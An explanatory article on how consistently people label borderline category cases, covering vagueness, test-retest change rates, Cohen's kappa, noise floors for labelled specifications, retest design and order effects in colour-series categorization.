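# How consistently people classify borderline cases: repeat judgments, order effects and the noise floor of human labels

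## Borderline cases and the ways their labels vary

A borderline case is an item to which a category word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. An olive is a borderline case of "fruit" because it grows on a tree and has a stone, but people rarely put olives in fruit salad. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked the same people questions of this kind twice. In *Natural categories*, they contrast bookends, a borderline case of "furniture", with chairs, which clearly belong, and cucumbers, which clearly don't. Rugs, paintings and televisions are also borderline cases of furniture, according to *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, 2006). *Categories and Concepts*, from the online psychology textbook Noba, gives the kitchen sink as a borderline "kitchen utensil".

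Most of the time, nobody needs to decide a borderline case. When someone does need a decision and asks people for a label, meaning a plain yes or no, people usually give one. But the next person may give the opposite label, the same person may change their answer a month later, and either might have answered differently if they had seen other items first.

Some cases are doubtful only because the person judging them lacks a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry gives the example of a boy who may or may not be obese. His mother cannot tell by looking, so she calculates his body mass index, which may settle it. The entry calls this a relative borderline case, because the doubt depends on the means of finding out, and uses "absolute borderline case" for one where no possible inquiry could remove the doubt. The distinction matters for collecting labels because more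 information resolves only some disagreements. The boy's height and weight will help labellers who have seen only a photograph of him, but a more precise measurement won't help labellers who are unsure whether a man 180 cm tall counts as "tall".

### Vague words and ordered series

A vague predicate is a word or phrase that has borderline cases and seems unaffected by very small differences between items. "Tall" is the usual example. A man one metre in height is not tall, and Hampton (2007) notes in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* that another tenth of a millimetre would not make him tall. "Prime number" is not vague, because no number is a borderline case. Vague words also include verbs such as "love" and nouns such as "game" and "justice", which Égré (2026) lists in *Vagueness* alongside "old" and "beautiful".

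Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity, which is much easier to fix. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean somebody's offspring of any age or a young person. A labeller who is unsure which sense the question intends can ask, and a one-line reply settles it. But the labeller may still doubt whether a sixteen-year-old is a child, because "young person" has borderline cases too. Asking whether an olive is a fruit raises a little of both problems. An olive is clearly a fruit in the botanical sense, but whether it is one in the shopper's sense remains unclear.

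A vague word can leave both its threshold and its criterion open. The threshold is how much of the relevant quality a person requires before applying the word. For "tall", one speaker might require 178 cm and another 184 cm. The criterion is which quality the person treats as relevant. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) illustrates both with three people arguing over whether chess and hiking are sports. One thinks a sport needs competition. The other two disagree with the first about the criterion because they think a sport needs physical effort, but they can still disagree with each other about the threshold if only one of them finds hiking strenuous enough. The yes and no labels alone would look much the same whichever disagreement produced them.

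To study a threshold closely, it helps to use an ordered series, in which items are arranged in small steps from a clear member of one category to a clear member of another. Philosophers call this a sorites series, from the Greek word for a heap, after an old puzzle about how many grains of wheat make one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry gives three conditions for the puzzle: the items must lie along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as height for "tall"; neighbours must differ only slightly or not noticeably at all; and the word must be true of the first item and false of the last.

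In a forced march, a person goes through the series one step at a time and must answer yes or no at each step. Someone who says "tall" at two metres and has stopped by one metre fifty must have switched between two men they could barely tell apart. Philosophers disagree about whether the series contains a hidden boundary, but anyone can record where the answers switch. That point may move if the person starts from the other end. *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* tests for this shift with coloured squares that range from green to blue.

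Another way to use the series is to ask many people about each height and plot the share who say "tall". If everybody had the same fixed threshold, the plot would jump from 0% to 100% at that height. Égré contrasts that step with the smooth S-shaped curve that results if the threshold varies according to a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. On that curve, about 16% of people call a man of 175 cm tall, rising to 50% at 180 cm, 70% at just under 183 cm and about 84% at 185 cm.

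The curve has the same shape whether people have fixed thresholds that differ from person to person or each person picks a new threshold every time they are asked.

### What one round of labels cannot separate

A large group of labellers could give the man 70% "yes" answers in several ways.

Perhaps 70% of the people always call him tall and 30% never do. This is pure between-person disagreement, because people label the same item differently but each would give the same label if asked again next month.

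Alternatively, the people may all be alike, each saying "tall" with probability 0.7 on each occasion, independently of what they said before. This is pure within-person inconsistency, where one person gives different labels to the same item on two occasions. A person can say yes and then no, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or no and then yes, with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so we would expect 42% of the group to change their answer.

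The share of repeated judgments in which the second answer differs from the first is the change rate. For someone who says yes with probability *p* each time, independently, it is

change rate = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The formula gives 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 50% when *p* is 0.5. A change rate well above 50% therefore cannot come from such random variation, so something must have pushed the answers in opposite directions on the two occasions.

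The order of the items could do that. Suppose half the group sees the man after a run of very tall men and half after a run of very short ones. 50% of people would call him tall after either run, 10% after neither, and the remaining 40% after only one of the runs, the same one for all of them. Whichever run that is, 90% say yes in one order and 50% in the other, and the pooled figure is again 70%. If everyone were retested in the same order, no answers would change, and an investigator might conclude that people had firm opinions. If every order were reversed, 40% would change their answer, and the result would look much like that of the group of waverers.

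| How the 70% "yes" arises | Two people disagree in round one | Change rate, same order | Change rate, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always say yes, 30% always say no | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone says yes with probability 0.7 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 40% of people follow the order | 42% | 0% | 40% |

The round-one column is the same in every row. The chance that two people drawn at random from any group give different labels is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, because it depends only on the overall share of "yes". The share of nonmodal responses, meaning answers other than the most common one, is also 30% in every row. Adding more people would only make the estimate of that 70% more precise. Telling the rows apart requires a second round, and identifying the last row requires presenting the cases in a different order in that round.

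Real groups will be mixtures. If 60% always say yes, 20% always say no and 20% toss a coin, the item still gets 70% yes, but the change rate is 10%, half of the coin-tossers. If each person has their own probability of saying yes, the change rate is 2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2*V*, where *m* is the average of those probabilities and *V* is their variance. For a given average, the more people differ from one another, the fewer answers change on a retest. Unless something shifts between the rounds, people cannot change their own answers more often than two different people disagree. These results assume that a person's second answer is independent of the first. People who repeat an answer they remember will look steadier than they are.

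People who use labels seldom ask the same annotators to label the same items again. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, notes that researchers who merge people's labels into a single "correct" answer and researchers who treat disagreement as information are both comparing different people at one point in time. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, propose combining agreement between people with each person's consistency over time. They suspect genuine differences of perspective where people disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, and an ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work, where people also disagree with themselves. They expect to find few items on which people agree with each other but not with themselves. This fits the arithmetic above, because such items would require something like a change of opinion across the whole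 group, and they mention the period around #MeToo as a possible case. Their scheme is a sensible guide to where to look for explanations, but a pattern of agreement cannot by itself establish why somebody changed an answer.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest summary of consistency across a list of items is raw agreement, the share of items that get the same label twice. The two labels may come from two people or from one person on two occasions. When they come from one person, raw agreement is 100% minus the change rate, so a person who changes 12 labels out of 100 has a raw agreement of 88%.

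Whether 88% is good depends partly on how much agreement would turn up by luck. Someone who labels nearly everything "yes" will match their earlier labels most of the time without reading the items. Cohen's kappa is agreement between two sets of labels after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each set of labels uses each category. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance level gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number.

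If the person says yes to half of the 100 items in each round, two unrelated sets of labels with that split would match by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the items. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76. If the person instead says yes to 90 items in each round and again changes 12, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa falls to (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

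James mentions that people call this the kappa paradox, but the low value in this example reflects real inconsistency in the "no" labels. With an even split, 44 of the 50 items labeled "no" in round one get the same label again, but with the 90 to 10 split, only 4 of the 10 do. If the "no" labels are the ones that matter, for example because they mark unsafe products, the second set is far worse than its 88% agreement suggests. If the two kinds of mistake are about equally serious, 88% may be the more useful figure. It's best to report both kappa and raw agreement, along with the split. Verbal grades such as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement add little because, as James points out, researchers do not all accept the same cut-offs.

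Neither number can be used to tell which items changed labels. The 12 changed labels could all belong to 30 borderline items in an otherwise easy list, which would make the change rate for those items 40%. Adding more easy items, such as chairs and cucumbers, would raise raw agreement without making anyone more consistent about borderline items such as bookends.

### Labelled specifications and the noise floor

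Labels are often used to settle what a rule means. A labelled specification is a written rule whose meaning is fixed or tested by the labels people give to examples. In one scenario that Hampton and colleagues wrote for their participants, a national food agency is drafting a regulation, and an advisory panel must decide which produce belongs in the chapter on vegetables. Suppose the rule reads, "The quality checks in this chapter apply to all vegetables and to no other produce," and the agency then asks people to label some examples. Everyone marks spinach and carrots as covered and apples as not covered, while 70% mark parsley as covered. The agency writes "covered" next to parsley and publishes the list.

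AI developers work in a similar way when they use examples that people have labelled to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories such as plant species or offensive posts. The labels largely take the place of a definition, and developers use further labels to test whether the program has learned the category.

The agency's list gives one fixed answer per item, and people who label parsley afresh will not all agree with it. If 70% still label it "covered", that answer disagrees with 30% of the new labels, while "not covered" would disagree with 70%. The lowest possible disagreement rate for a single answer is therefore 30%. The noise floor for a whole list is the lowest rate at which any fixed set of answers can disagree with fresh labels from the same source. For spinach, carrots, apples and parsley in equal numbers, it is 7.5%.

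Agreement between labellers is a poor substitute for this figure, although Abercrombie and colleagues observe that researchers often treat it as an upper bound on a model's performance. Two people labelling parsley agree only 58% of the time, yet always answering "covered" matches 70% of labels. James also relays a warning against using agreement as a hard ceiling.

Anyone who relies on a labelled specification needs to know the noise floor to set a target that a person or program can reach. Even the best possible list would fall short of 95% agreement on items like parsley. They also need it to tell whether a disagreement with the labels is a mistake worth correcting or only the variation they would get by asking for the labels again.

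## Asking the same people twice

### The 1978 experiment

In the best-known attempt to get the same labels twice, McCloskey and Glucksberg gave 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 pairs, each made up of an item and a category name, such as "apple" and "fruit". The students said whether each item belonged to its category, then answered the same questions again about a month later.

Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, on a scale up to 10. Because these were different people, nobody could adjust a typicality rating to fit a yes or no they had just given. Ten more students looked for items that only partly overlap with a category, as a tool used by both carpenters and plumbers might. People may hesitate over such an item even if they are sure what the category word means. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) reports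 that the published data leave out every item that at least one of the ten picked, which cut the list from 540 to 492.

The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about the clear cases. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their minds. Verheyen and colleagues report that, overall, 17% of answers differed from the most common answer for the item and 12% changed when the question was repeated.

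That 12% is an average that includes many easy items. Hampton set aside the ten remaining carpenter's tools. Of the other 482 items, 324 got a "yes" between 5% and 95% of the time, and the students were nearly unanimous about the remaining 158. If nobody changed an answer on those 158, the change rate for the 324 was about 18%. That figure still combines items that split the students evenly with items that nine in ten agreed on.

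The appendix to the 1978 paper gives results for each item. In one category, the five most typical items, all rated above 8.5, each had 2% to 5% nonmodal responses. The next twelve, rated between 6.4 and 8.3, had 13% to 47%. Each percentage covers 60 answers, two from each of 30 students, which is sometimes enough to work out the change rate. An item at 2% had one nonmodal response, and the student who gave it must have given the opposite answer in the other session, so exactly one student in 30, or about 3%, changed. An item at 47% had 28 nonmodal responses, which could have come from 14 students who took the minority view both times, from 28 who each took it once, or from a mixture. Hampton notes that changed answers correlated highly with disagreement in the group, so the change rates for such items were probably well above 12%.

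Students disagreed with themselves on 12% of the questions, but two students picked at random would have disagreed more often. The rate would have been about 28% if every item had drawn 17% nonmodal responses, and 17% if the nonmodal responses had all fallen on items with an even split, so the true figure must lie between the two. If the students had all been alike, each answering afresh with the same odds, they would have disagreed with each other about as often as with themselves. Some must therefore have held a steady view that differed from their classmates', unless they remembered their earlier answers, which would be hard to do for 540 pairs after a month.

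### Later retests of category labels

Verheyen and colleagues ran a similar retest with 60 first-year psychology students at KU Leuven in Belgium, again about a month apart. Their 132 pairs covered three ordinary categories (fish, sports and tools) and three ad hoc ones, which people put together for a particular purpose (things to save from a house fire, ways of getting from Brussels to London, and hunting weapons). The students changed 16.06% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19.00% for the ad hoc ones, or about 23 answers per student across all six categories. The researchers had expected ad hoc categories to be less stable because they are less firmly established in memory, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

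Seventy-three percent of the students changed at least one answer in every category, and each of the others was fully consistent in only one. Nobody was fully consistent about tools. Only 8 of the 132 items drew no changes, all of them clear members of their categories: goldfish and trout; skiing, swimming and tennis; axe and hammer; and people, as something to rescue from a fire. The list also included clear nonmembers, but for each of these, at least one student changed an answer.

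Several things probably made these rates higher than the 1978 figure. Verheyen and colleagues chose their categories because earlier work had found groups of people using different criteria for them. The older studies covered a broader range of categories, including the retest by Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), which had a change rate of 10%. The Leuven students could also answer "unknown" if they didn't recognise an item or couldn't tell which meaning was intended, and a move from "unknown" to "yes" counted as a change. A student who looked up an unfamiliar fish between the two sessions would therefore have added to the rate without wavering. Most of the Leuven items were also borderline cases, which probably raised the rate further.

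In Koriat and Sorka's *The construction of categorization judgments* (2015), 33 undergraduates at the University of Haifa labelled 100 pairs seven times, four times in one session and, a week later, three more times. Over the six rounds after the first, they repeated their first answer 89% of the time.

| Retest | People | Pairs | Time between rounds | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCloskey and Glucksberg | 30 | 540 | About a month | 12% |
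| Koriat and Sorka | 33 | 100 | Same day to one week | 11% |
| Verheyen and colleagues, ordinary categories | 60 | 72 | About a month | 16% |
| Verheyen and colleagues, ad hoc categories | 60 | 60 | About a month | 19% |

The lists differ too much for the small differences between rows to mean much. Koriat and Sorka picked many of their items because people disagreed or wavered about them, which should raise the change rate. But half of the six repeats came in the same session as the first answer, when people could more easily remember it, and that should lower the rate.

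For each of the 100 pairs in the Haifa study, Koriat and Sorka calculated how often people repeated their first answer and how many other people had given that answer in round one. The correlation between the two was 0.81. Someone with only one round of labels can therefore make a decent guess at which items people would waver on, but can't calculate the change rate.

Confidence also helps a little in predicting whether someone will repeat an answer. Each time they answered, the students rated how sure they were from 0 to 100. First-round answers that they later repeated at least three times had an average confidence of 86, compared with 62 for answers they repeated at most twice. The answers they repeated more often had also taken them less time to give (4.1 seconds against 6.1). But even when students were 100% confident in an answer, they did not always give it again.

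### Typicality ratings and listed examples

Yes-or-no answers are a crude measure, so people might be more consistent when they can express degrees. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou tested this by asking people to rate the typicality of the same items twice, between an hour and a month apart. Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, reports that a person's two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.80 on average for every delay longer than an hour. Ratings from two different people correlated at only 0.30 to 0.60 on average, depending on the group.

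Many labels can change between rounds even when the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.80. Suppose the ratings in each round follow a bell curve, and those above the average count as a "yes". About 20% of the labels would then differ between rounds. A cut-off far from the average would produce fewer changes, because fewer items would lie near it.

In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, Hampton and Passanisi asked students in Sicily to rate items from six categories twice, two weeks apart. The average correlation was 0.62 between a student's own two sets of ratings and 0.37 between different students. The researchers chose items of moderate typicality, which may have lowered the correlations, since correlations tend to fall when items are very similar. For the category "science", where most items got high ratings, the average correlation within the same student was only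 0.42.

People are even less consistent when they have to come up with the items themselves. Francis Bellezza asked people to list members of a category, then asked them again a week later. Scott reports an overlap score of 0.69 between the same person's two lists and 0.44 between two different people's. When people listed properties of what a word refers to, the scores were about 0.50 for the same person and about 0.20 for different people.

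Barsalou concluded from results like these that people put concepts together as they need them, rather than retrieving a fixed structure from memory. Scott disagrees. Lists depend on what comes to mind that day, so unsurprisingly they vary more than ratings. The ratings that changed were mostly for items of intermediate typicality, and Scott suggests that people have more room to move in the middle of a seven-point scale. Barsalou later found that people rank items more consistently than they rate them, which supports Scott's suggestion. But inconsistent use of the scale can't be the whole explanation, because the students in 1978 gave yes or no answers and still changed their minds about the intermediate items. That doesn't show that Barsalou is right about concepts, though, because a person with a perfectly stable concept and a slightly shifting threshold would also change their answers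 for items near the threshold.

For anyone judging a set of labels, the most important lesson here may be about averages. The average of many people's ratings can be very stable even if the individuals are not. If *n* people rate the items and the average correlation between two of them is *r*, the usual formula for the reliability of their average is

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 20 people and a correlation of 0.37, the reliability of the group's averages comes to 0.92. Hampton and Passanisi found similar reliabilities for typicality, from 0.89 to 0.96, in every category except science. Koriat and Sorka report 0.92 for the yes and no answers of their 33 students, who changed 11% of those answers. A high figure means that another group of the same size would produce much the same averages, but it is very weak evidence of whether one labeller would give the same answer tomorrow.

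### Moral and legal judgments

All of these people sorted things like fish and furniture. There is far less evidence on moral judgments. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) call the stability of these judgments over time relatively neglected. Rehren (2022), in a blog post with the same title, cites a 2017 study by Helzer and colleagues as an exception.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to judge the same acts three times, 6 to 8 days apart. The acts came from sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing others. Some of the judgments changed. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* examines surveys that developers could use to give AI systems moral goals. It finds that these surveys almost always ask people only once, so it cites the instability in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results as a problem.

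*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's judgments about far-fetched dilemmas of this kind were about as stable, on three measures, as their answers to two questionnaires on more ordinary moral values, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire. People changing their minds in light of reasons could not easily explain the changes. This matters because a labeller who thinks of a better argument improves the labels, so only wavering counts as noise.

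None of these studies asked anyone to apply a legal rule. Verheyen and colleagues do mention a French example of courts changing how they classify things. In 2015 a court in Tarbes went against an earlier ruling by the country's highest court of appeal that involuntary homicide cannot be committed on a fetus. This is closer to between-person disagreement, because one court disagreed with another. Measuring a judge's own consistency would require giving the same judge the same case twice, preferably without the judge noticing the repeat.

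Some people will probably change some of their answers to moral and legal questions when asked again, as they did with categories. But the 11% to 19% change rates in the table don't carry over, because they come from university students labelling everyday items with nothing at stake. A moral dilemma is a story, so people may remember it much more easily than one word pair out of 540, and they may want to appear consistent. Both would lower the change rate. People may also keep thinking about the dilemma or argue about it with friends, which would raise the rate. Anyone who needs a figure for moral or legal labels will therefore have to run their own retest.

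### Designing a retest

The interval has to be long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough that they don't learn much about the subject. If people remember and repeat a share *m* of their answers, and would otherwise change those at the same rate as the rest, the observed change rate is (1 − *m*) times the true rate, which is the rate if they remembered nothing. With a true rate of 20% and a quarter of the answers remembered, the observed rate would be 15%. Most of the retests above waited between one week and a month. Judging by Barsalou's ratings, the exact length may not matter much beyond about an hour, at least with long lists of words. With a dozen memorable cases, a month is safer than a week. It also helps to mix in new items and to ask people, after the second round, which answers they remembered.

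It takes three rounds to distinguish people who changed their view for good from people who waver. If everyone whose answer changed between rounds one and two has permanently changed their view, none of them will go back to their first answer in round three. If each of them instead says yes with a fixed probability *p* in every round, independently of their other answers, half of them will go back, whatever *p* is. The sequence yes, no, yes has probability *p*²(1 − *p*) and the sequence no, yes, no has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². These add up to *p*(1 − *p*), which is half of 2*p*(1 − *p*), the probability of changing between rounds one and two.

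With only two rounds, the direction of the changes can also help distinguish random wavering from a shift in the whole group. People who waver at random should move from yes to no about as often as from no to yes. If 20 people change their answer to an item and 16 of them go from yes to no, something has probably shifted the whole group, such as a news story or a different set of neighbouring items. Random wavering would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

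A forced choice between yes and no gives the simplest change rate, but it makes people guess if they don't know what the item is. To address this, Koriat and Sorka let people mark items as unfamiliar in a trial run. They dropped lamprey from that analysis because 11 of the 21 participants had marked it, then replaced four unfamiliar items and removed the option for the main experiment. That seems better than keeping the option and counting every use as a change. If a retest does need a third option, it should keep "I don't know what this is" separate from "it's somewhere in between", because only the second concerns a borderline case. The report should then give separate rates for switches between yes and no and for moves into and out of the third option.

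The items should appear in a new random order for each person in each round, as they did in the Haifa experiment. Repeating the same order would hide order effects. A new order lets them show up as changed answers, but doesn't distinguish them from ordinary wavering. To measure order effects, one can give half the people their original order again and the other half a new one, then compare how often each half changes its answers. The same people have to see both versions of whatever is varied. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make this point about the wording of moral questions, where comparing two groups that each see one wording does not accurately estimate how large the effects are. A 10-point difference between groups could mean that 10% of people follow the wording, or that 30% move one way and 20% the other.

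A retest also needs some items that nobody should find difficult. If people change their answers about whether hammers are tools, they are probably misclicking or not paying attention. If they change 4% of their answers to such items and the slips are independent, each answer has about a 2% chance of being a slip, since 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 is roughly 0.04. Subtracting the 4% from the change rate for borderline items would overcorrect, because slips don't affect how often someone changes if they were already equally likely to give either answer. The clear items should include nonmembers as well as members, since every clear nonmember in the Leuven study drew at least one change.

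Clear-cut control items should stay out of the headline figure. Hampton and Passanisi put one very typical item and one clear nonmember in each list, then removed both before the analysis. When they kept such items in a later study, consistency and agreement both rose, as one would expect.

Deciding which people to exclude is harder. Hampton and Passanisi removed two students whose ratings had little to do with the rest of the group's, and five who seemed to have copied from each other. Restoring the suspected copiers changed the correlations only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.61 within students and from 0.37 to 0.39 between them. Removing the two outliers is riskier in principle, because someone with an unusual but steady view of a category also disagrees with the group. For a retest, failing on the clear items is a better reason to exclude someone than disagreeing about the borderline ones.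 Some people also drop out. Of the 65 students Verheyen and colleagues invited, 60 finished both sessions. Paid online labellers may be much harder to bring back, and the careless ones may be the least likely to return.

Typicality ratings are not a reliable way to find borderline items. Hampton found that typicality predicts the share of "yes" answers well overall, with a correlation of 0.89 across the 1978 items. But among candidate fish with typicality ratings between 5 and 6, that share ranged from 20% to 90%. Whales and seals got fewer "yes" answers than their typicality would predict, perhaps because they look like fish but people know they aren't. A small pilot that asks for the labels themselves will find borderline items more directly. It should use different people, or at least take place before the retest. Selecting the items that changed most in a retest and then reporting their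 change rate from that same retest overstates the rate, because some of those items changed by chance.

The results should then include a change rate for each item, or for groups of items with a similar split in the pilot, as well as the average. The rate for a single item is imprecise unless many people label it twice. If 6 out of 30 people change their answer, the observed rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 37%. Estimating a rate of 20% to within five points either way takes roughly 250 people. Even for the eight items on which none of the 60 students in Leuven changed their answer, the true change rates could be up to about 5%. With a few dozen labellers, it is better to group the items and report, for example, one rate for those with a nonmodal share above 30% and another for those below 10%.

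## How the order of a graded series moves the boundary

Reversing an ordered series tests order effects more cleanly than reshuffling a list, because the investigator keeps every item and changes only the direction.

### Measuring the shift

Suppose 15 coloured squares range from a clear blue (square 1) to a clear green (square 15). A person names the colour of each square once in order from 1 to 15, once from 15 to 1, and once in random order. If they call squares 1 to 7 "blue" and squares 8 to 15 "green", their switch is at 7.5.

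Over several runs, people rarely give such tidy answers. The usual method is therefore to fit an S-shaped curve to the share of "green" answers at each square. A common choice is the logistic curve,

share of "green" at square *x* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *b*)/*w*)).

Here *b* is the balance point, where "blue" and "green" are equally likely, and *w* is the number of squares past it at which the share of "green" reaches 73%, so a larger *w* means a more gradual change. The investigator fits separate curves to the upward, downward and random runs, choosing for each the *b* and *w* that make the recorded answers most probable, and then compares the three balance points.

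When people classify a graded series in order, they may keep the starting category for longer and so switch late in both directions, which is called hysteresis. If the boundary is fixed, they switch at the same place whichever end they start from. In negative hysteresis, also called enhanced contrast, they leave the starting category early.

| Outcome | Switch going up from blue | Switch going down from green | Labels for squares 7, 8 and 9 |
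|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 9.5 | 6.5 | "Blue" going up, "green" going down |
| Fixed boundary | 8.5 | 8.5 | The same in both directions |
| Negative hysteresis | 6.5 | 9.5 | "Green" going up, "blue" going down |

In the top and bottom rows, the same three squares get both labels. To establish hysteresis, one therefore has to know which label went with which direction, not just that the labels differed between directions.

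The random runs help show whether both directions moved the switch point or only one did. Order still affects them, since each square follows another, but no single direction dominates.

The formula assumes that everyone agrees at the ends of the series, which isn't always true. In the 1960s, G. Fisher made 15 drawings that gradually turn a man's face into a girl holding a mirror, and showed them to people in random order. Égré's *Soritical Series and Fisher Series* reports that 29 of 200 people saw the girl first on the drawing that most favoured the man, and 7 of 200 saw the man first on the drawing at the other end. A curve that has to run from 0% to 100% fits such data badly, and because there is more disagreement at one end than the other, it may put the balance point in the wrong place. Adding a lower and an upper limit to the formula solves this.

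Researchers should also calculate the shift for each person before averaging. If half of a group switches two squares late and the other half two squares early, the pooled balance points will coincide, and the group will seem to have a fixed boundary even though nobody in it has one. A person who switches once in a sorted run provides one observation of where the switch comes, so the run's 15 answers should not count as 15 separate pieces of evidence. The precision of the result depends on the number of runs and people.

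### Why people expected hysteresis

Kalmus (1979) had already found early switching in colour naming, but the philosophers who later took an interest in ordered series mostly looked for hysteresis. Hans Kamp, for example, tried to find it in an unpublished experiment with colour patches.

It was reasonable to expect people to keep using the first colour's name into the middle of a graded series. Égré suggested in 2009 that people who are unsure what to call a shade may repeat their last answer. Another possibility was that the middle shades contain cues for both colours, and that people rely on the cues for the colour they started with until the others become too strong. Égré's own experience seemed to fit. In a series of 13 shades from red to orange, the middle one looked rather red to him alongside the redder shades and rather orange alongside the more orange ones. He added, however, that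 neighbouring colours often exaggerate differences instead.

Hock and colleagues had earlier found hysteresis in vision, using a display in which dots light up in alternating pairs at the opposite corners of an imaginary rectangle. People see the dots moving either up and down or from side to side, and are more likely to see motion along the shorter path. When the researchers gradually changed the ratio of height to width from 0.5 to 2.0, or from 2.0 to 0.5, people kept seeing the original motion for longer. Hock and colleagues concluded that the hysteresis was in what people saw, because nobody was ever in doubt about which motion they were seeing. Égré pointed out that people looking at a blue-green square see one particular shade but are unsure what to call it, so any persistence there might come from how they choose an answer.

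The psychologists Lindsey and Brown and the philosopher Diana Raffman tried this with colours in a 2005 pilot study. People could call each patch "blue", "green" or "?", and Raffman took "?" to mean "borderline". Égré described the results as hysteresis because people stayed with their starting colour for longer, so the switch from blue to green came at a different place from the switch from green to blue.

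U of T Mississauga's *Out of the blue*, a report on a lecture by Raffman, describes what happened when experimenters reversed the series partway through. As soon as people switched from "blue" to "green", the experimenters showed them the previous patch again. People now called it green, though they had called it blue a few seconds earlier.

Raffman predicted something like this in the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she proposed that when people switch to a new category, it spreads backwards over some of the items they have just passed. This would let a person change labels without treating two neighbours differently at the same moment, because by the time they call one patch green, they are also ready to call the previous one green. Critics reply that this explains how people behave in a forced march but does not address the sorites paradox itself. The claim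 about behaviour is still testable, and the reversal supports it.

### The 2013 experiments

In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013), Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley looked for hysteresis in complete runs from one colour to the other. In both experiments, people switched categories early.

The first experiment had 19 participants and two colour ranges, green to blue and yellow to orange, with 15 shades in each. Every participant completed 1,440 trials, an average of 48 for each shade. In one task they chose between the two colour names, and in the other they matched each shade to visible colour samples. In the naming task, people switched early from the starting colour's name to the other name, but the researchers found no effect of order in the matching task.

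In the second experiment, people saw one colour name at a time and agreed or disagreed that it applied; the analysis covered 25 participants. This is closer to ordinary labelling, where the question is usually whether an item belongs to one category. People switched early here too, so early switching evidently doesn't depend on having a second name to switch to. On a scale from 0 at one end of the series to 1 at the other, the balance points for the two directions were 0.48 and 0.52 in one comparison and 0.47 and 0.54 in another. Since people switched early, the lower number in each pair belongs to the runs that started from 0.

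A series of 15 shades has 14 steps from one end to the other, so a gap of 0.04 is a little over half a step, and a gap of 0.07 is almost exactly one step.

A one-step gap has little effect on the labels as a whole. If the curves for the two directions differ only in position, the expected number of "blue" answers per run differs by the number of steps in the gap. A one-step gap is therefore a difference of about one answer in 15, or 7%, and a half-step gap is a difference of about 3%.

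But nearly all of that difference falls on the middle shades. Suppose people's thresholds for "green" follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two steps, so that the share of "green" answers rises from 16% to 84% over four steps. If the boundaries for the two directions are one step apart, 60% of people coming from the blue end would call the middle shade "green", compared with 40% of people coming from the green end, so the most common label would depend on where people started.

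### Agreeing that a square is "blue and not blue"

The second experiment also included contradictory descriptions such as "blue and not blue". People were more willing to agree with these for shades around the middle of the range than for clear examples of either colour.

A shifting threshold alone would not make someone agree that a square is both blue and not blue. They might call the middle shade blue on one occasion and not blue on the next. But if they judged the whole description by one threshold, they would never agree with it, because the shade would fall on one side of the threshold wherever it lay.

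So either people use the word more loosely when they accept the contradiction, or something changes between the first half of the description and the second. Égré later developed a mathematical model of the second explanation. It assumes that people have a slightly noisy sense of how tall or loud something is and compare it with a personal threshold, which can shift, for instance when the question is whether someone is "clearly tall" rather than just "tall". The model can reproduce how often people accept "tall and not tall" compared with "tall" and "not tall" separately. More simply, people may take "blue and not blue" to mean "blue in some ways but not in others", as they might in conversation.

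A labeler who agrees with both "blue" and "not blue" for the same square is not necessarily careless, unless they do so just as often with clear blues.

### Early switching and persistence together

*Vagueness, hysteresis, and the instability of color* (Raffman, 2017) says that the experiment in Raffman's 2014 book revealed both hysteresis and enhanced contrast. For complete runs through a colour series, the main finding of Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley was the opposite of hysteresis. People who mention these experiments often say that they show hysteresis. Åkerman's *Review of Diana Raffman, Unruly Words* describes the 2014 study as evidence of a hysteresis effect, and the report of Raffman's lecture also mentions only hysteresis.

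It may seem odd that people should leave a category early and yet cling to the new one as soon as they have switched. A simple model shows that the two are compatible. Suppose that two things influence each answer besides the square itself. Contrast with the squares a person has been looking at makes the current one seem *a* steps further from them than it really is. Attachment to the last answer pulls the other way by *h* steps. If the balance point without either influence is *b*, then

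switch going up = *b* − *a* + *h*

switch going down = *b* + *a* − *h*.

A complete run shows hysteresis if attachment is stronger than contrast, and negative hysteresis if contrast is stronger. If they are equally strong, the boundary seems fixed even though both affect the judgments.

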